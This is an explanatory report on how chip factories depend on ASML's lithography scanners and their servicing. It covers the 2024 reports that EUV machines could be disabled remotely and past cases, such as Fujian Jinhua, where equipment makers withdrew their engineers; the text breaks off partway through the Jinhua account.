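# Lithography tool servicing and remote disablement as leverage over chip factories

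## How chip factories depend on lithography machines and the firms that service them

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, thin discs about 30 cm across. The fabs that make the most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run large AI models, all rely on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. These machines use light to project circuit patterns onto wafers. Buyers still rely on ASML after the sale for servicing, which includes installation, maintenance, repair, spare parts, software updates and technical help. A government with authority over ASML, or over one of the few other firms whose machines a fab cannot do without, could therefore try to slow or stop a fab in another country by giving orders to its supplier. How well that would work depends on details such as which parts wear out, how quickly,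 and who knows how to replace them.

### How light patterns a wafer

A fab builds a chip in many patterned layers, repeating roughly the same cycle for each. One machine deposits a film of conducting or insulating material on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. The scanner then sends light through or off a mask, a master copy of the pattern, to project a shrunken image onto the resist. Baking and developing the resist uncovers some areas of the film. Reactive gases etch those areas away, and the fab strips off the remaining resist before starting the next layer. For some layers the fab also fires ions into the silicon to alter its electrical behaviour. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, turning a wafer into finished chips takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

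The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD (critical dimension) is the feature size and λ the wavelength of the light. NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ stands for whatever the chipmaker can gain through masks, illumination and chemistry. For dense parallel lines k₁ cannot drop below 0.25 in a single exposure. The older method, immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography (immersion DUV), uses 193 nm light and keeps a film of water between lens and wafer, which lifts the numerical aperture to 1.35. Its floor is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and with optics of 0.33 aperture the floor drops to about 10 nm. In practice Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML conference slides, rate such machines at 13 nm,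 and a newer "high-NA" model with 0.55 optics at 8 nm. (Process names such as "3 nm" are marketing labels and match none of these lengths.)

A fab can get below the 36 nm floor with DUV by splitting a dense pattern over several masks and exposing the layer several times. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) estimates that one EUV exposure replaces three or four DUV patterning cycles on a 7 nm process, and that a 5 nm process without EUV might take as many as a hundred steps. Each added cycle takes machine time and risks misalignment, which raises costs and leaves fewer working chips on the wafer. When people in the industry say that advanced AI chips "need" EUV, they mostly mean that making them without it costs more and lowers yield. Immersion DUV can make fairly advanced chips, but the cost is steep for the current generation. ASML sells its main EUV model for volume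 production of 2 nm processors and leading-edge DRAM, the fast working memory that AI systems use in large amounts, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*.

EUV machines print only the most intricate layers of a chip. DUV machines still print most layers, so an advanced fab needs working scanners of both types and servicing for both.

### Inside an EUV scanner

An EUV scanner is roughly the size of a double-decker bus and contains more than a hundred thousand components, according to Works in Progress. AnandTech's *ASML Delivers First 2nm-Generation Low-NA EUV Tool, the Twinscan NXE:3800E* put the typical price at about $180 million in 2024. Almost every solid absorbs the machine's 13.5 nm light, so it steers the light with mirrors in a vacuum instead of glass lenses. Generating the light is a violent process that has caused much of the recorded downtime.

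An EUV lithography machine makes its light from droplets of molten tin, which a generator releases into a vessel at about 50,000 a second, based on the pulse rate in Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a forum summary of a company talk. The generator wears out, but its working life grew from around 100 hours in 2014 to over 1,000 hours (about six weeks of continuous running) in 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). Early machines had to stop for a tin refill. ASML slides from 2019 list an inline refill among the improvements of the NXE:3400C model. That year, a first-hand account from EUV Litho, a company that runs workshops on the technology, described a system that lets the user add solid tin bars without depressurising the chamber. The fab's own staff can therefore refill the tin.

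A carbon-dioxide drive laser with tens of kilowatts of power hits each droplet twice. A weak pulse flattens the droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma hot enough to radiate at 13.5 nm. ASML slides from 2018, hosted by EUV Litho, list the laser's reliability among the factors that determine the light source's uptime, along with the droplet generator's life, automation and protection of the collector. ASML does not seem to publish a service interval for the laser. Because the laser is so powerful, repairs presumably fall to specialists from ASML or from Trumpf, the German company that makes it.

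The collector is a curved mirror 650 mm across that gathers the light from the plasma and sends it onward. Tin debris settles on it and dulls it. According to Chen's summary of the 2021 talk, a collector suffered a 10% drop after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days, which ASML presented as an improvement. The scanner can keep running with a dull collector, but photoresist needs a set dose of light, so each exposure takes longer and output falls. This is why Maas and colleagues quote throughput for a clean collector. At some point, replacing the mirror costs the fab less than the lost output. Replacement used to require engineers to take apart a big part of the scanner to reach the mirror. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* gave 8 to 10 hours for a mirror replacement on the NXE:3400C, down from 48 hours, while ASML claimed in its slides that replacing the collector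 took under 8 hours.

Debris removal may get harder again because ASML is developing a 1,000-watt light source that fires three lasers at 100,000 droplets a second. More droplets mean more debris, which requires a new system to remove it, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*.

For the mirrors after the collector, drift is a bigger problem than wear. One set shapes the light and directs it onto the mask, which reflects it. Another set, the projection mirrors, shrinks the reflected image fourfold and focuses it on the wafer. The mirrors absorb some of the light, warm up and change shape very slightly. The scanner corrects most of this itself, using a sensor in the wafer stage to measure distortions in the image and small actuators to adjust the optics during normal running. Replacing a projection mirror is much harder. The German optics firm Zeiss makes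 these mirrors for ASML, and no fab could plausibly produce its own.

The mask rides on a stage that accelerates back and forth as it scans. Heat in the clamp that holds the mask can shift the pattern, and ASML has added local cooling to limit this. Stray particles are the other hazard, since a particle on the mask prints the same defect on every chip. Many fabs cover the mask with a pellicle, a very thin film that keeps particles out of focus. Other companies supply the pellicles, and the masks belong to the fab and its customers, so this part of the machine's upkeep is mostly outside ASML's control.

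The last part is the wafer stage, which moves the wafer from one exposure field to the next. ASML's scanners have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* gives a maximum field size of 26 by 33 mm, and Maas and colleagues count 96 such fields on a wafer. Each layer must align with the one beneath it to within around a nanometre. At that scale, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter, so the scanner needs continual calibration. During ordinary production, the fab uses separate tools to measure printed wafers and send corrections back to the scanner from one wafer to the next.

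Public sources rarely record who does which servicing job. ASML keeps support staff at individual fabs and backs them with second-line specialists; its annual report profiles one in Chandler, Arizona. A fair guess is that fab staff handle consumables and daily calibration, ASML does or supervises the exchange of large modules such as the droplet generator and the collector, and ASML and its suppliers handle the laser and the optics. The division probably changes over time as customers learn from working with ASML. Engineers from ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the largest foundry (a maker of chips to other firms' designs), worked side by side to bring EUV into production. Works in Progress reports that Anthony Yen, the TSMC director who oversaw EUV development there, described the two companies as "one team".

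Even a crew that can change a collector without help needs a replacement collector. ASML reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers' sites and its own factories, so spares circulate through its warehouses and repair centres. A fab without access to this supply has only the parts it holds in stock.

### How much of the time the machines run

Availability is the share of time a machine is ready to expose wafers. It was poor at first for EUV. AnandTech reported that ASML's machines averaged around 75% in 2019, partly because of planned updates. By mid-2021, individual machines ranged from 75% to 95%, according to Chen's summary. In 2022, SemiWiki put availability at a little less than 90% for the EUV fleet, about 93% for the then-new NXE:3600D and about 95% for DUV machines.

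Even at 93%, a scanner produces nothing for some 50 hours a month. That lost time is expensive on a machine that, according to Maas and colleagues, first passed 3,000 wafers in a single day in February 2022. These percentages also describe fleets with full vendor support, so they do not directly show what would happen without ASML's engineers and parts.

Uptime is rising for high-NA EUV scanners, as it did for earlier EUV machines. Cherney (2026), in *Exclusive-ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips*, reported roughly 80% uptime in February. van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, gave 84% for July and a target of 90% for the fourth quarter. Chipmakers depend most on a machine's maker during this early phase. *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* (van Gerven, 2026) explained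 that adjustments and repairs may keep a high-NA scanner down for relatively long periods even after a customer formally accepts it. Cherney expected chipmakers to need two to three years to bring the machines into manufacturing. Intel has moved faster, by its own account. A joint announcement from ASML (2026) and Intel in September 2026 described high-NA scanners as already in volume production at Intel's foundry business.

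### Software updates and paid upgrades

ASML says its scanners could not print the features of advanced chips without the control software it develops. Some of that software simulates the process in advance to find the best settings, and some uses measurements of finished wafers during production to compute a correction for each exposure. An update can therefore change what a machine can do, as well as fix faults. For example, ASML (2026) describes AI tools that search for better settings for the EUV source. In early tests at one customer, these tools increased the light reaching the wafer, and ASML mentions no new hardware.

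Software also helps engineers diagnose faults. Scanners generate terabytes of data, and ASML has begun using AI models to trace the causes of faults from error logs and service records. In early pilots, the models identified certain faults more than 70% faster than before and matched engineers' accuracy. These records are presumably valuable because they come from many machines at many sites. Without ASML's help, a fab would have only its own logs and its staff's memory. Diagnosis is easier where a fab permits remote connections to its machines, but those connections have also raised worries that the machines could be disabled remotely.

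Without updates, a scanner would very likely keep printing with the software it already has, but the fab would not get improvements or fixes for bugs found later.

Field upgrades are larger changes that customers pay for after delivery. They can raise a machine's speed, the precision with which it stacks layers, or both. The NXE:3800E is the clearest example. SemiWiki reported in 2022 that the model was planned to start above 195 wafers an hour and reach 220 through later upgrades. In 2025 ASML began shipping it at the full 220, 37% more than its predecessor, and upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to match. ASML's finance chief says these upgrades shifted a substantial portion of EUV revenue from machine sales to the servicing line. Early buyers therefore waited months after delivery for ASML's engineers to provide part of the performance they had planned for. A buyer who fell out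 with ASML before the upgrade would have a slower scanner than it had counted on.

### ASML's servicing business

ASML's "net service and field option sales" were €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its total sales of €32.7 billion, according to the *Financial performance* chapter of its annual report. These sales grew by 26% that year, while sales of new machines grew by 12%. The company attributes the growth to a larger installed base (all its machines in use at customers' sites), heavier use of the machines by some customers, and more EUV upgrades. The direct costs of this business were about €4.0 billion, leaving a gross margin of 51%, only slightly below the margin on new machines.

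The €8.2 billion covers paid upgrades as well as maintenance, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, and the published accounts do not separate the two. Headcount gives a better sense of the labour involved. Around 10,000 of ASML's more than 44,000 employees work in customer support, looking after thousands of machines that customers want to run around the clock.

New machines are few by comparison. ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, including 48 EUV systems (44 standard and four high-NA). It had shipped 190 EUV systems by the spring of 2023, and its sales in 2024 and 2025 bring the total to more than 280, not counting the last three quarters of 2023. Output is rising. ASML (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that it has capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines this year, and that it plans to increase both by 30% in 2027.

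Only about half a dozen companies buy EUV scanners for making chips. Maas and colleagues map the existing and planned sites: TSMC in Taiwan and Arizona, Samsung in South Korea and Texas, SK Hynix in South Korea, Intel in the United States, Ireland and Israel, Micron in the United States and Taiwan, and the newcomer Rapidus in Japan. TSMC leads the foundry market by a wide margin, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate DRAM. ASML has also depended on these customers. In 2012, when it was struggling to pay for EUV development, Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of the company. Far more companies buy DUV machines, and China accounts for a good part of those sales.

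DUV machines also last a long time. About 95% of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, some with their second or third owner. ASML runs a programme to keep the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s, working until at least 2035. To do this, it has to deal with obsolete electronics, parts that suppliers no longer make, and the retirement of engineers who knew the design. The work includes recovering lost documentation and reverse engineering. This may mean that old scanners are hard to keep going without ASML. It might equally suggest that a determined outsider could learn to maintain them, since ASML itself has had to relearn some of how they work from the hardware.

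### The other machines a fab cannot do without

Other firms supply the machines for the rest of the chipmaking cycle. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both Californian, and Tokyo Electron of Japan make the machines that deposit and etch films. Tokyo Electron also supplies nearly all of the equipment that coats and develops photoresist alongside EUV scanners. KLA, another Californian company, makes the inspection and measuring tools that catch defects before they ruin a whole batch. All four sell service contracts and post engineers at customers' sites. Etching chambers need new parts regularly because the plasma inside erodes their walls. If every machine for any one step stops, the line stops. Fabs are less dependent on a single supplier for deposition and etching than for EUV, because several of these firms compete and a fab could in principle switch, though it may need months to requalify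 a process on a different make of machine. The vendor's nationality matters as much to governments. Three of the four are American, so Washington can give orders directly to the companies and their engineers, whereas with ASML it must persuade The Hague or extend its own rules abroad.

### Four ways of applying pressure

An equipment maker or a government can influence a fab through its machines in four ways, which public debate often conflates. *Refusing new machines* means blocking sales. *Withholding servicing* means leaving installed machines in place but supplying no engineers, parts or updates. *Remote disablement* means stopping a machine from a distance, either by sending a command or by withholding an authorisation it needs to run. *Conditional support* means servicing machines only while the fab meets a stated condition.

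| | Speed | Reversibility | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new machines | Slow; the existing machines go on working, and the effect builds over years | Easy on paper, but the fab rejoins a queue | The vendor and the government that licenses its exports |
| Withholding servicing | Probably weeks to months before EUV output falls; longer for DUV | Engineers can return, though machines may then need repair and recalibration | The vendor, its local staff, its parts suppliers, and anyone else able to do the work |
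| Remote disablement | Potentially immediate, if the function exists | In principle a second command; wafers in process may be lost | The vendor, and the fab in so far as it has left the connection open |
| Conditional support | No faster than the checks, plus the time the sanction takes | Built in, since support resumes when the fab complies | The vendor, a government, an inspector or certifier, and the fab itself |

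The familiar way to put pressure on a chip factory is to refuse to sell it new machines. ASML's immersion DUV scanners already needed a Dutch export licence, and in November 2025 the European Union extended the requirement to all its member states. Refusing a sale costs ASML little in a boom, because it can send the machine to the next customer in line. It ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of orders on its books. But refusing new sales does not affect the scanners a factory has already installed.

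If servicing were withheld, how quickly a scanner declined would depend on its wearing parts. Based on figures from 2019 to 2021, an EUV scanner would need a new droplet generator after about six weeks, and its collector would lose a tenth of its performance in about the same time. Newer machines may last longer, and a fab that expected a cutoff would stockpile spares. DUV scanners should decline more slowly because they have no tin and no collector of this kind. In either case, the fab would probably lose output and precision gradually and strip some machines for parts to repair others. The few real withdrawals of servicing are the best guide to how long a fab can hold out. Getting engineers to cooperate with a cutoff would also be harder than it looks, because many of those who would have to stay away live in the country under pressure.

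Remote disablement would be the fastest form of leverage, but also the easiest to guard against once a fab suspects it, because the owner can disconnect the machine and accept slower diagnosis. Disconnecting does not help if the machine needs periodic authorisation from the vendor. A software licence that lapses unless ASML renews it would also stop the machine without anyone sending a command. There is little public information on whether ASML's scanners contain either mechanism.

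Conditional support has little force unless one of the other options follows when the fab breaks a condition. It also requires knowing what the fab is making. An engineer who changes a collector can see how many wafers the machine has exposed, but it is much harder to tell from the scanner whether those wafers carry phone processors or AI accelerators, and a foundry's customers pay it to keep such information confidential.

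## The 2024 reports that ASML could switch off machines in Taiwan

Nearly everything the public has heard about remote disablement at ASML goes back to one Bloomberg story, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, published on 21 May 2024. Bloomberg's sources described something vaguer than what many readers took from it, which was that someone in the Netherlands can switch off Taiwan's chip factories. Campaigners for controls on AI chips have cited the story as support for that stronger claim.

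### What Bloomberg published

Bloomberg did not name its sources. Two of them said US officials had privately raised concerns with Dutch and Taiwanese officials about what would happen if Chinese aggression grew into an attack on Taiwan. Two others said ASML had reassured the Dutch government, at a meeting on the threat, that it could disable the machines remotely. They added that the Netherlands had run simulations of a possible invasion to assess the risks. Bloomberg did not report that either of these two had seen the function work, and it gave no date for the meeting and no results from the simulations.

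The Taipei Times (2024) printed a nearly complete text of Bloomberg's story. The reported shut-off applies to ASML's EUV machines, and Bloomberg made no such claim about the older DUV scanners. EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and "as part of that", according to the sources, ASML can remotely force a shut-off that would act as a kill switch. The sources also said that the machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. If so, ASML could also stop a scanner without a kill switch, by withholding a part such as a droplet generator.

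TSMC's part in this is even less clear. Bloomberg's opening sentence says that ASML and TSMC both "have ways to disable" the machines, but the article then describes a remote ability only for ASML. Bloomberg Law's headline, *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), omits the word "remotely", while the South China Morning Post's headline applies it to both companies. Bloomberg never explained what TSMC would do. Its closest hint is a remark that, under joint service contracts, customers such as TSMC do some of the routine maintenance and have access to their own machines' systems.

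ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not answer Bloomberg's emails.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Other outlets repeated the story within days, and several altered it. heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* reported that ASML had given its assurance to the US government, but Bloomberg had said it was the Dutch government. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) added that TSMC had given the same assurances. The headline of Evertiq's *ASML* attributed the anonymous account to the company, as "we can disable our machines remotely". The Bangkok Post ran most of Bloomberg's text under a new opening, "Plans are in place", which suggests that somebody had decided when and how to use the ability, though Bloomberg had reported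 only that the ability existed.

The worst technical error was in Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled*, which limited the claim to High-NA scanners, at about €350 million each. Bloomberg had written of the whole EUV line, at more than €200 million each. The mistake may have come from photographs, since the South China Morning Post and Evertiq both illustrated the story with a High-NA machine. If Techzine had been right, the ability would have covered few or none of TSMC's machines at the time. Techzine's article also referred readers to another piece on why TSMC did not need the new model yet.

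IO+'s *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML's boardroom* (2024) said the machines were in China, where ASML has never sold an EUV scanner. OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), a machine-written summary in an incident database, called the shut-off "AI-enabled", which Bloomberg's text does not support. TNW's *ASML could reportedly brick its machines in Taiwan if China invades* (2024) was more open about its guesswork. It noted that ASML's control software has millions of lines of code, thought it "not unlikely" that one of them held a kill switch, and ended by saying it was uncertain whether ASML could disable the machines at all. ASML declined to comment to TNW as well.

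### Three things "remotely disable" could mean

The phrase could describe a stop command, a software authorisation that lapses, or the slow failure of machines left without engineers and spare parts. An official who heard ASML's assurance in a meeting might well have passed it on without distinguishing among the three.

#### A stop command

In this version, someone at ASML sends an instruction that halts the scanner or keeps it from restarting. Bloomberg's phrase "force a shut-off" fits this version best, because it describes an action taken at a particular moment. Two days after the story, a lawmaker asked Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. According to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024), he answered that "it can be done" and that any machinery "linked online" could be stopped remotely. His answer was weaker than the headline,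 because he was speaking of connected machines in general and did not say that TSMC's scanners accept outside commands or that he had asked ASML.

Ni and Li (2024) quoted Luo Guozhao, the founder of a Chinese technology company, in *阿斯麦向荷兰政府保证,有能力远程瘫痪台积电位于台湾地区最先进的极紫外光刻机*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Luo said that disabling a lithography machine remotely would not be technically hard because many machines have network links for upgrades and fault diagnosis. He added that people in the industry knew this but kept quiet because it was bad for a company's image. He offered no evidence about ASML, and a Chinese state newspaper had reason to publish his claim.

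A vendor whose engineers can log in to a machine's control system with service privileges can very likely stop the machine. An invasion would call for locking it so that its owner could not start it again, which is harder. ASML may well be able to stop its scanners without having built any way to lock them.

#### An authorisation that lapses

The scanner might instead depend on a licence key or a signed message that ASML has to keep renewing. Makers of industrial software often sell licences that expire, but there is almost no direct evidence that ASML's scanners work this way. Bloomberg's sources linked the shut-off to servicing and updates. NL Times took this to mean that the shut-off would use the same channel, which could be stretched to include ASML withholding a renewal. A periodic check would be hard to hide from TSMC, whose engineers would see what happened whenever a scanner lost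 its connection for long. If such a check exists, ASML's biggest customers probably know about it and have agreed to it.

#### Machines that fail without their maker

TSMC's own public statements come closest to this version. Bloomberg quoted Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, telling CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". Bloomberg dated that interview to September 2023, but Liu had said much the same on CNN in the summer of 2022. He explained then that a TSMC fab depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis. He did not mention a switch. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that nobody needed to plan TSMC's destruction, because it could not keep producing without foreign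 equipment such as ASML's.

Evertiq argued that ASML might never have to disable its EUV machines remotely, because they need many technicians who would be unlikely to stay in Taiwan through an invasion. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, argue that having an EUV machine does not give its holder the ability to maintain it well enough to run at competitive performance and scale. It took ASML and its suppliers years of trial and error to learn to keep the machines within their tolerances.

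But their case concerns a smuggled scanner or loose components in a Chinese laboratory. An occupier of Taiwan would take over a working fab with its stock of parts, its records and perhaps many of the people who ran it. TSMC's staff already do some of the routine maintenance. It matters a great deal how many of them would work for an occupier, but this can't be determined from public sources. Going by how fast droplet generators and collectors wear, output would fall over weeks or months, which is slower than the sources' "quickly" implies.

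There is strong evidence that scanners would eventually fail without ASML's support, even if they contain no secret function. ASML could plausibly send a stop command to a connected scanner, and this is probably the kind of thing the reports meant, but nobody has shown that the scanner would stay stopped. The idea that scanners depend on an authorisation that lapses is still conjecture, though it is the only one of the three mechanisms that would stop a scanner on a fixed date and also work after an occupier had disconnected it.

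### What ASML and the Dutch government have said since

ASML later gave details of its link to customers' machines while answering a different allegation. In the spring of 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company he suspected an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it and circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". According to Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, the document lists 314 EUV machines in use and 26 that ASML has decommissioned. In it ASML claims that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* likewise reported that ASML monitors the machines online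 and that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs.

This is better evidence than anything in the 2024 story that the machines normally stay connected to ASML. It also shows that ASML would notice if an occupier disconnected them. But a remote stop would require the machines to accept instructions from outside, and a channel that carries status reports out of a fab does not necessarily allow that.

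DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) summarised the company's argument that an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so nobody could easily move one, let alone run it, without ASML knowing. The coverage of ASML's defence does not mention a remote stop, although a firm with a dependable kill switch might have added that it could turn the machine off. This omission is weak evidence that ASML lacks such a switch, because the company had reason not to alarm its customers, and a remote command would not work on a stolen scanner that was not connected to a network.

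In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, written answers to a member of parliament about the China allegation, Sjoerdsma (2026) stated that the Dutch cabinet does not publicly discuss the content or nature of its contacts with individual companies or other countries. The questions were not about stopping machines remotely, but the same policy would cover the meeting that Bloomberg described, so the government is unlikely to confirm or deny it.

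### How fabs limit what a vendor can reach

Fabs tightly control connections to their machines, mostly to protect process settings, which are trade secrets, and to keep out malware, which can halt a production line. In August 2018 a virus spread through TSMC's factories after staff installed software on a new machine and connected it to the company's network. TSMC estimated the cost at about 3% of that quarter's revenue.

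Fabs usually keep production machines on their own network, separate from office computers and the open internet. A vendor's engineer connects remotely to a machine through a gateway that the fab controls. The fab checks the engineer's identity, opens a session for a particular task and a limited time, and can watch, record or end it. Updates arrive as files, which the fab scans for malware and may test on one machine before installing them on the others. Some fabs let certain data out through equipment that physically cannot pass traffic back in. The details of TSMC's arrangement with ASML are not public. According to Bloomberg, ASML said it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, but that leaves open what else it can reach.

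SEMI, the industry association for chip equipment and materials, has cybersecurity standards for fab equipment. TSMC helped draft the main one, E187, which SEMI published in 2022. It covers the Windows and Linux computers inside the equipment. Suppliers must ship machines with operating systems that still receive security fixes, and the machines must use secure network protocols, allow malware protection, and provide access controls and security logs. A companion standard, E188, covers delivering and installing equipment free of malware, including the scans suppliers must run beforehand.

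These standards guard against careless suppliers and the intruders they might let in, but a scanner could meet both standards and still contain a stop function that the supplier deliberately built into its control software. Finding such a function would mean examining millions of lines of code that ASML has little reason to show anyone, so a customer's main protection is to control the connection, backed by whatever the purchase contract forbids.

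### Would it work if the occupier cut the connection?

If China attacked and ASML did have a working stop command, the command would have to travel from the Netherlands to Taiwan, and an attacker could break that path at many points. Undersea cables carry almost all of the island's international traffic, and an invader might cut them on the first day for purely military reasons. A power failure would also break the connection. Soldiers who reached a fab with the scanners still online could unplug the gateway in minutes, and anyone planning such an operation since the May 2024 reports would know to do it.

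ASML would therefore have to act early, probably before anyone could be sure how far the attack would go. Around 90% of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and TSMC senior vice president Kevin Zhang said in May 2024 that the company made 99% of AI accelerators. If the crisis turned out to be a blockade or a bluff, ASML itself would have stopped that production. Nobody has said publicly whether the order would come from ASML's board, the Dutch cabinet or Washington.

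TSMC's engineers could disable the scanners without a remote connection by shutting them down by hand, erasing the control computers or smashing the optics. Bloomberg may have meant only this when it reported that TSMC had "ways to disable" them. The engineers could leave such sabotage until the last moment, but it would work only if they were willing to do it as an invading army approached.

Even if a shutdown command arrived in time, the fab might be able to undo its effects. If the command only halted the machine, someone could restart it. If it corrupted the control software, the fab might restore a backup, though recalibrating the scanner without ASML could take a long time. The shutdown would be much harder to undo if the machine needed a cryptographic key that only ASML held, or if the command damaged a module that only ASML could replace. ASML has not publicly indicated that either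 is the case.

An authorisation that expired unless renewed remotely would stop the scanners even if an occupier cut the network cable, but its usefulness would depend on the grace period. If scanners stopped after an hour without contact, any longer network fault would idle the fab. If they ran for thirty days, an occupier could keep producing for that long, by which time worn droplet generators would be close to slowing the machines anyway. At a fab with few spares, the switch would stop production a few weeks sooner than withdrawing support would. The difference would be larger at a fab that had stockpiled parts and kept its skilled staff.

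### The farm machines taken from Melitopol

Remote locks have worked in wartime on simpler equipment. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and hauled some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The dealership tracked the machines by GPS, and when the thieves tried to use the combine harvesters, they found that they had been locked remotely. CNN's source, an unnamed local businessman, said that the thieves appeared to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that they could make money by selling the harvesters for parts.

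The lock evidently worked on machines that still had a working connection, and it held for at least a few weeks. An EUV scanner would be harder to reach remotely because it sits in a cleanroom behind a network that the factory controls, while a harvester works outdoors and has its own mobile link. An occupier also wouldn't have to move the scanner. As Tom's Hardware noted, an EUV machine travels in pieces on several aircraft, so it would make more sense to run it where it stands.

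Breaking the lock might help an occupier less with a scanner than with a harvester, because an unlocked harvester needs only fuel and a driver, while an unlocked scanner still needs collectors. The harvesters were a dealer's stock, so locking them did not deprive a customer of a machine it had paid for. The scanners in Taiwan belong to TSMC, so ASML would be disabling its customer's property, with or without TSMC's agreement.

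### What a built-in stop would risk

A stop function meant for an invasion would also have to be secure in peacetime. The most obvious danger is that somebody could steal the credentials and might then be able to halt scanners remotely in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Europe, for ransom or on behalf of a state. Cory Doctorow raised this objection after the Melitopol story, arguing that if a manufacturer can disable tractors remotely, so can anyone who breaks into the manufacturer's systems. ASML has also had trouble with insiders. According to DutchNews, a 2018 US court case concerned a competitor that former employees had set up with stolen company secrets. Requiring several people to approve a stop, or limiting each key to one machine, would reduce the danger but make the function slower to use when it might be needed.

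The shutdown function could also be triggered by mistake. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that Microsoft estimated had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day. Recovery took days in many places, even though those computers had an operator nearby who could restart them. An EUV scanner that stopped in error would need careful recalibration, and some of the wafers waiting for it could spoil, since several steps in chipmaking tolerate only short delays. A lapse mechanism would be especially prone to such errors in Taiwan, where earthquakes and broken sea cables are common.

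The effect on customers' trust is harder to estimate. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology alliance, told the Global Times that if ASML made such a threat, customers all over the world would trust it less. He added that costs would rise if this distrust led countries to build separate supply chains. The paper wanted to embarrass Washington, but Xiang's worry about trust is reasonable, because a function that could stop a scanner in Taiwan would presumably exist in the same model in Arizona or Hiroshima. Beijing was annoyed by the talk of sabotage even before Bloomberg published anything. Ni and Li report that on 15 May a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office complained about American talk of "remotely paralysing" TSMC.

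EUV buyers have no other supplier, so in the short run they would probably respond by restricting ASML's remote connection to their machines. Faults would then take longer to diagnose, and ASML would lose the online monitoring it relied on in 2026 to show that none of its EUV machines was in China. The commercial risk is greater for DUV, because Nikon also sells DUV scanners and, according to The Economist, DUV exports to China brought in about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Bloomberg's sources never said that ASML could switch off DUV machines, but a Chinese fab manager deciding whether to leave one online has no way to check whether ASML can.

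## What happened when equipment makers withdrew their engineers

Nobody has publicly shown that a scanner can be stopped remotely, but equipment makers have withdrawn servicing, and two cases are well documented. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of DRAM, lost its foreign engineers in late 2018 and was facing a halt in production within about five months. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes the flash memory that stores data in phones and computers, lost its American suppliers' engineers in October 2022 and kept producing. The effect of losing engineers is hard to isolate in both cases because Washington also cut off new machines, parts and materials.

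### Jinhua, a factory with only a pilot line

Jinhua started in February 2016 with $5.6 billion from the Chinese government and Fujian province, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry, was developing DRAM technology for Jinhua under a licensing agreement and had sent engineers to Jinhua's site in Jinjiang. The plant had about 1,000 workers and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to Caixin's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), a Bloomberg report. Jinhua planned to make 60,000 a month, and its deadline for starting full-scale production was only months away.

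The US Commerce Department added Jinhua to its Entity List on 30 October 2018. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods that fall under US export controls, and for Jinhua the listing in effect banned those shipments. The fab was "nearing completion of substantial production capacity", according to the department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua) to the Entity List* (2018), so the department acted before most of that output existed.

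Applied Materials' staff left the same day. KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers too. ASML withdrew its staff within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. Many Jinhua employees learned of the departures only afterwards. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October.

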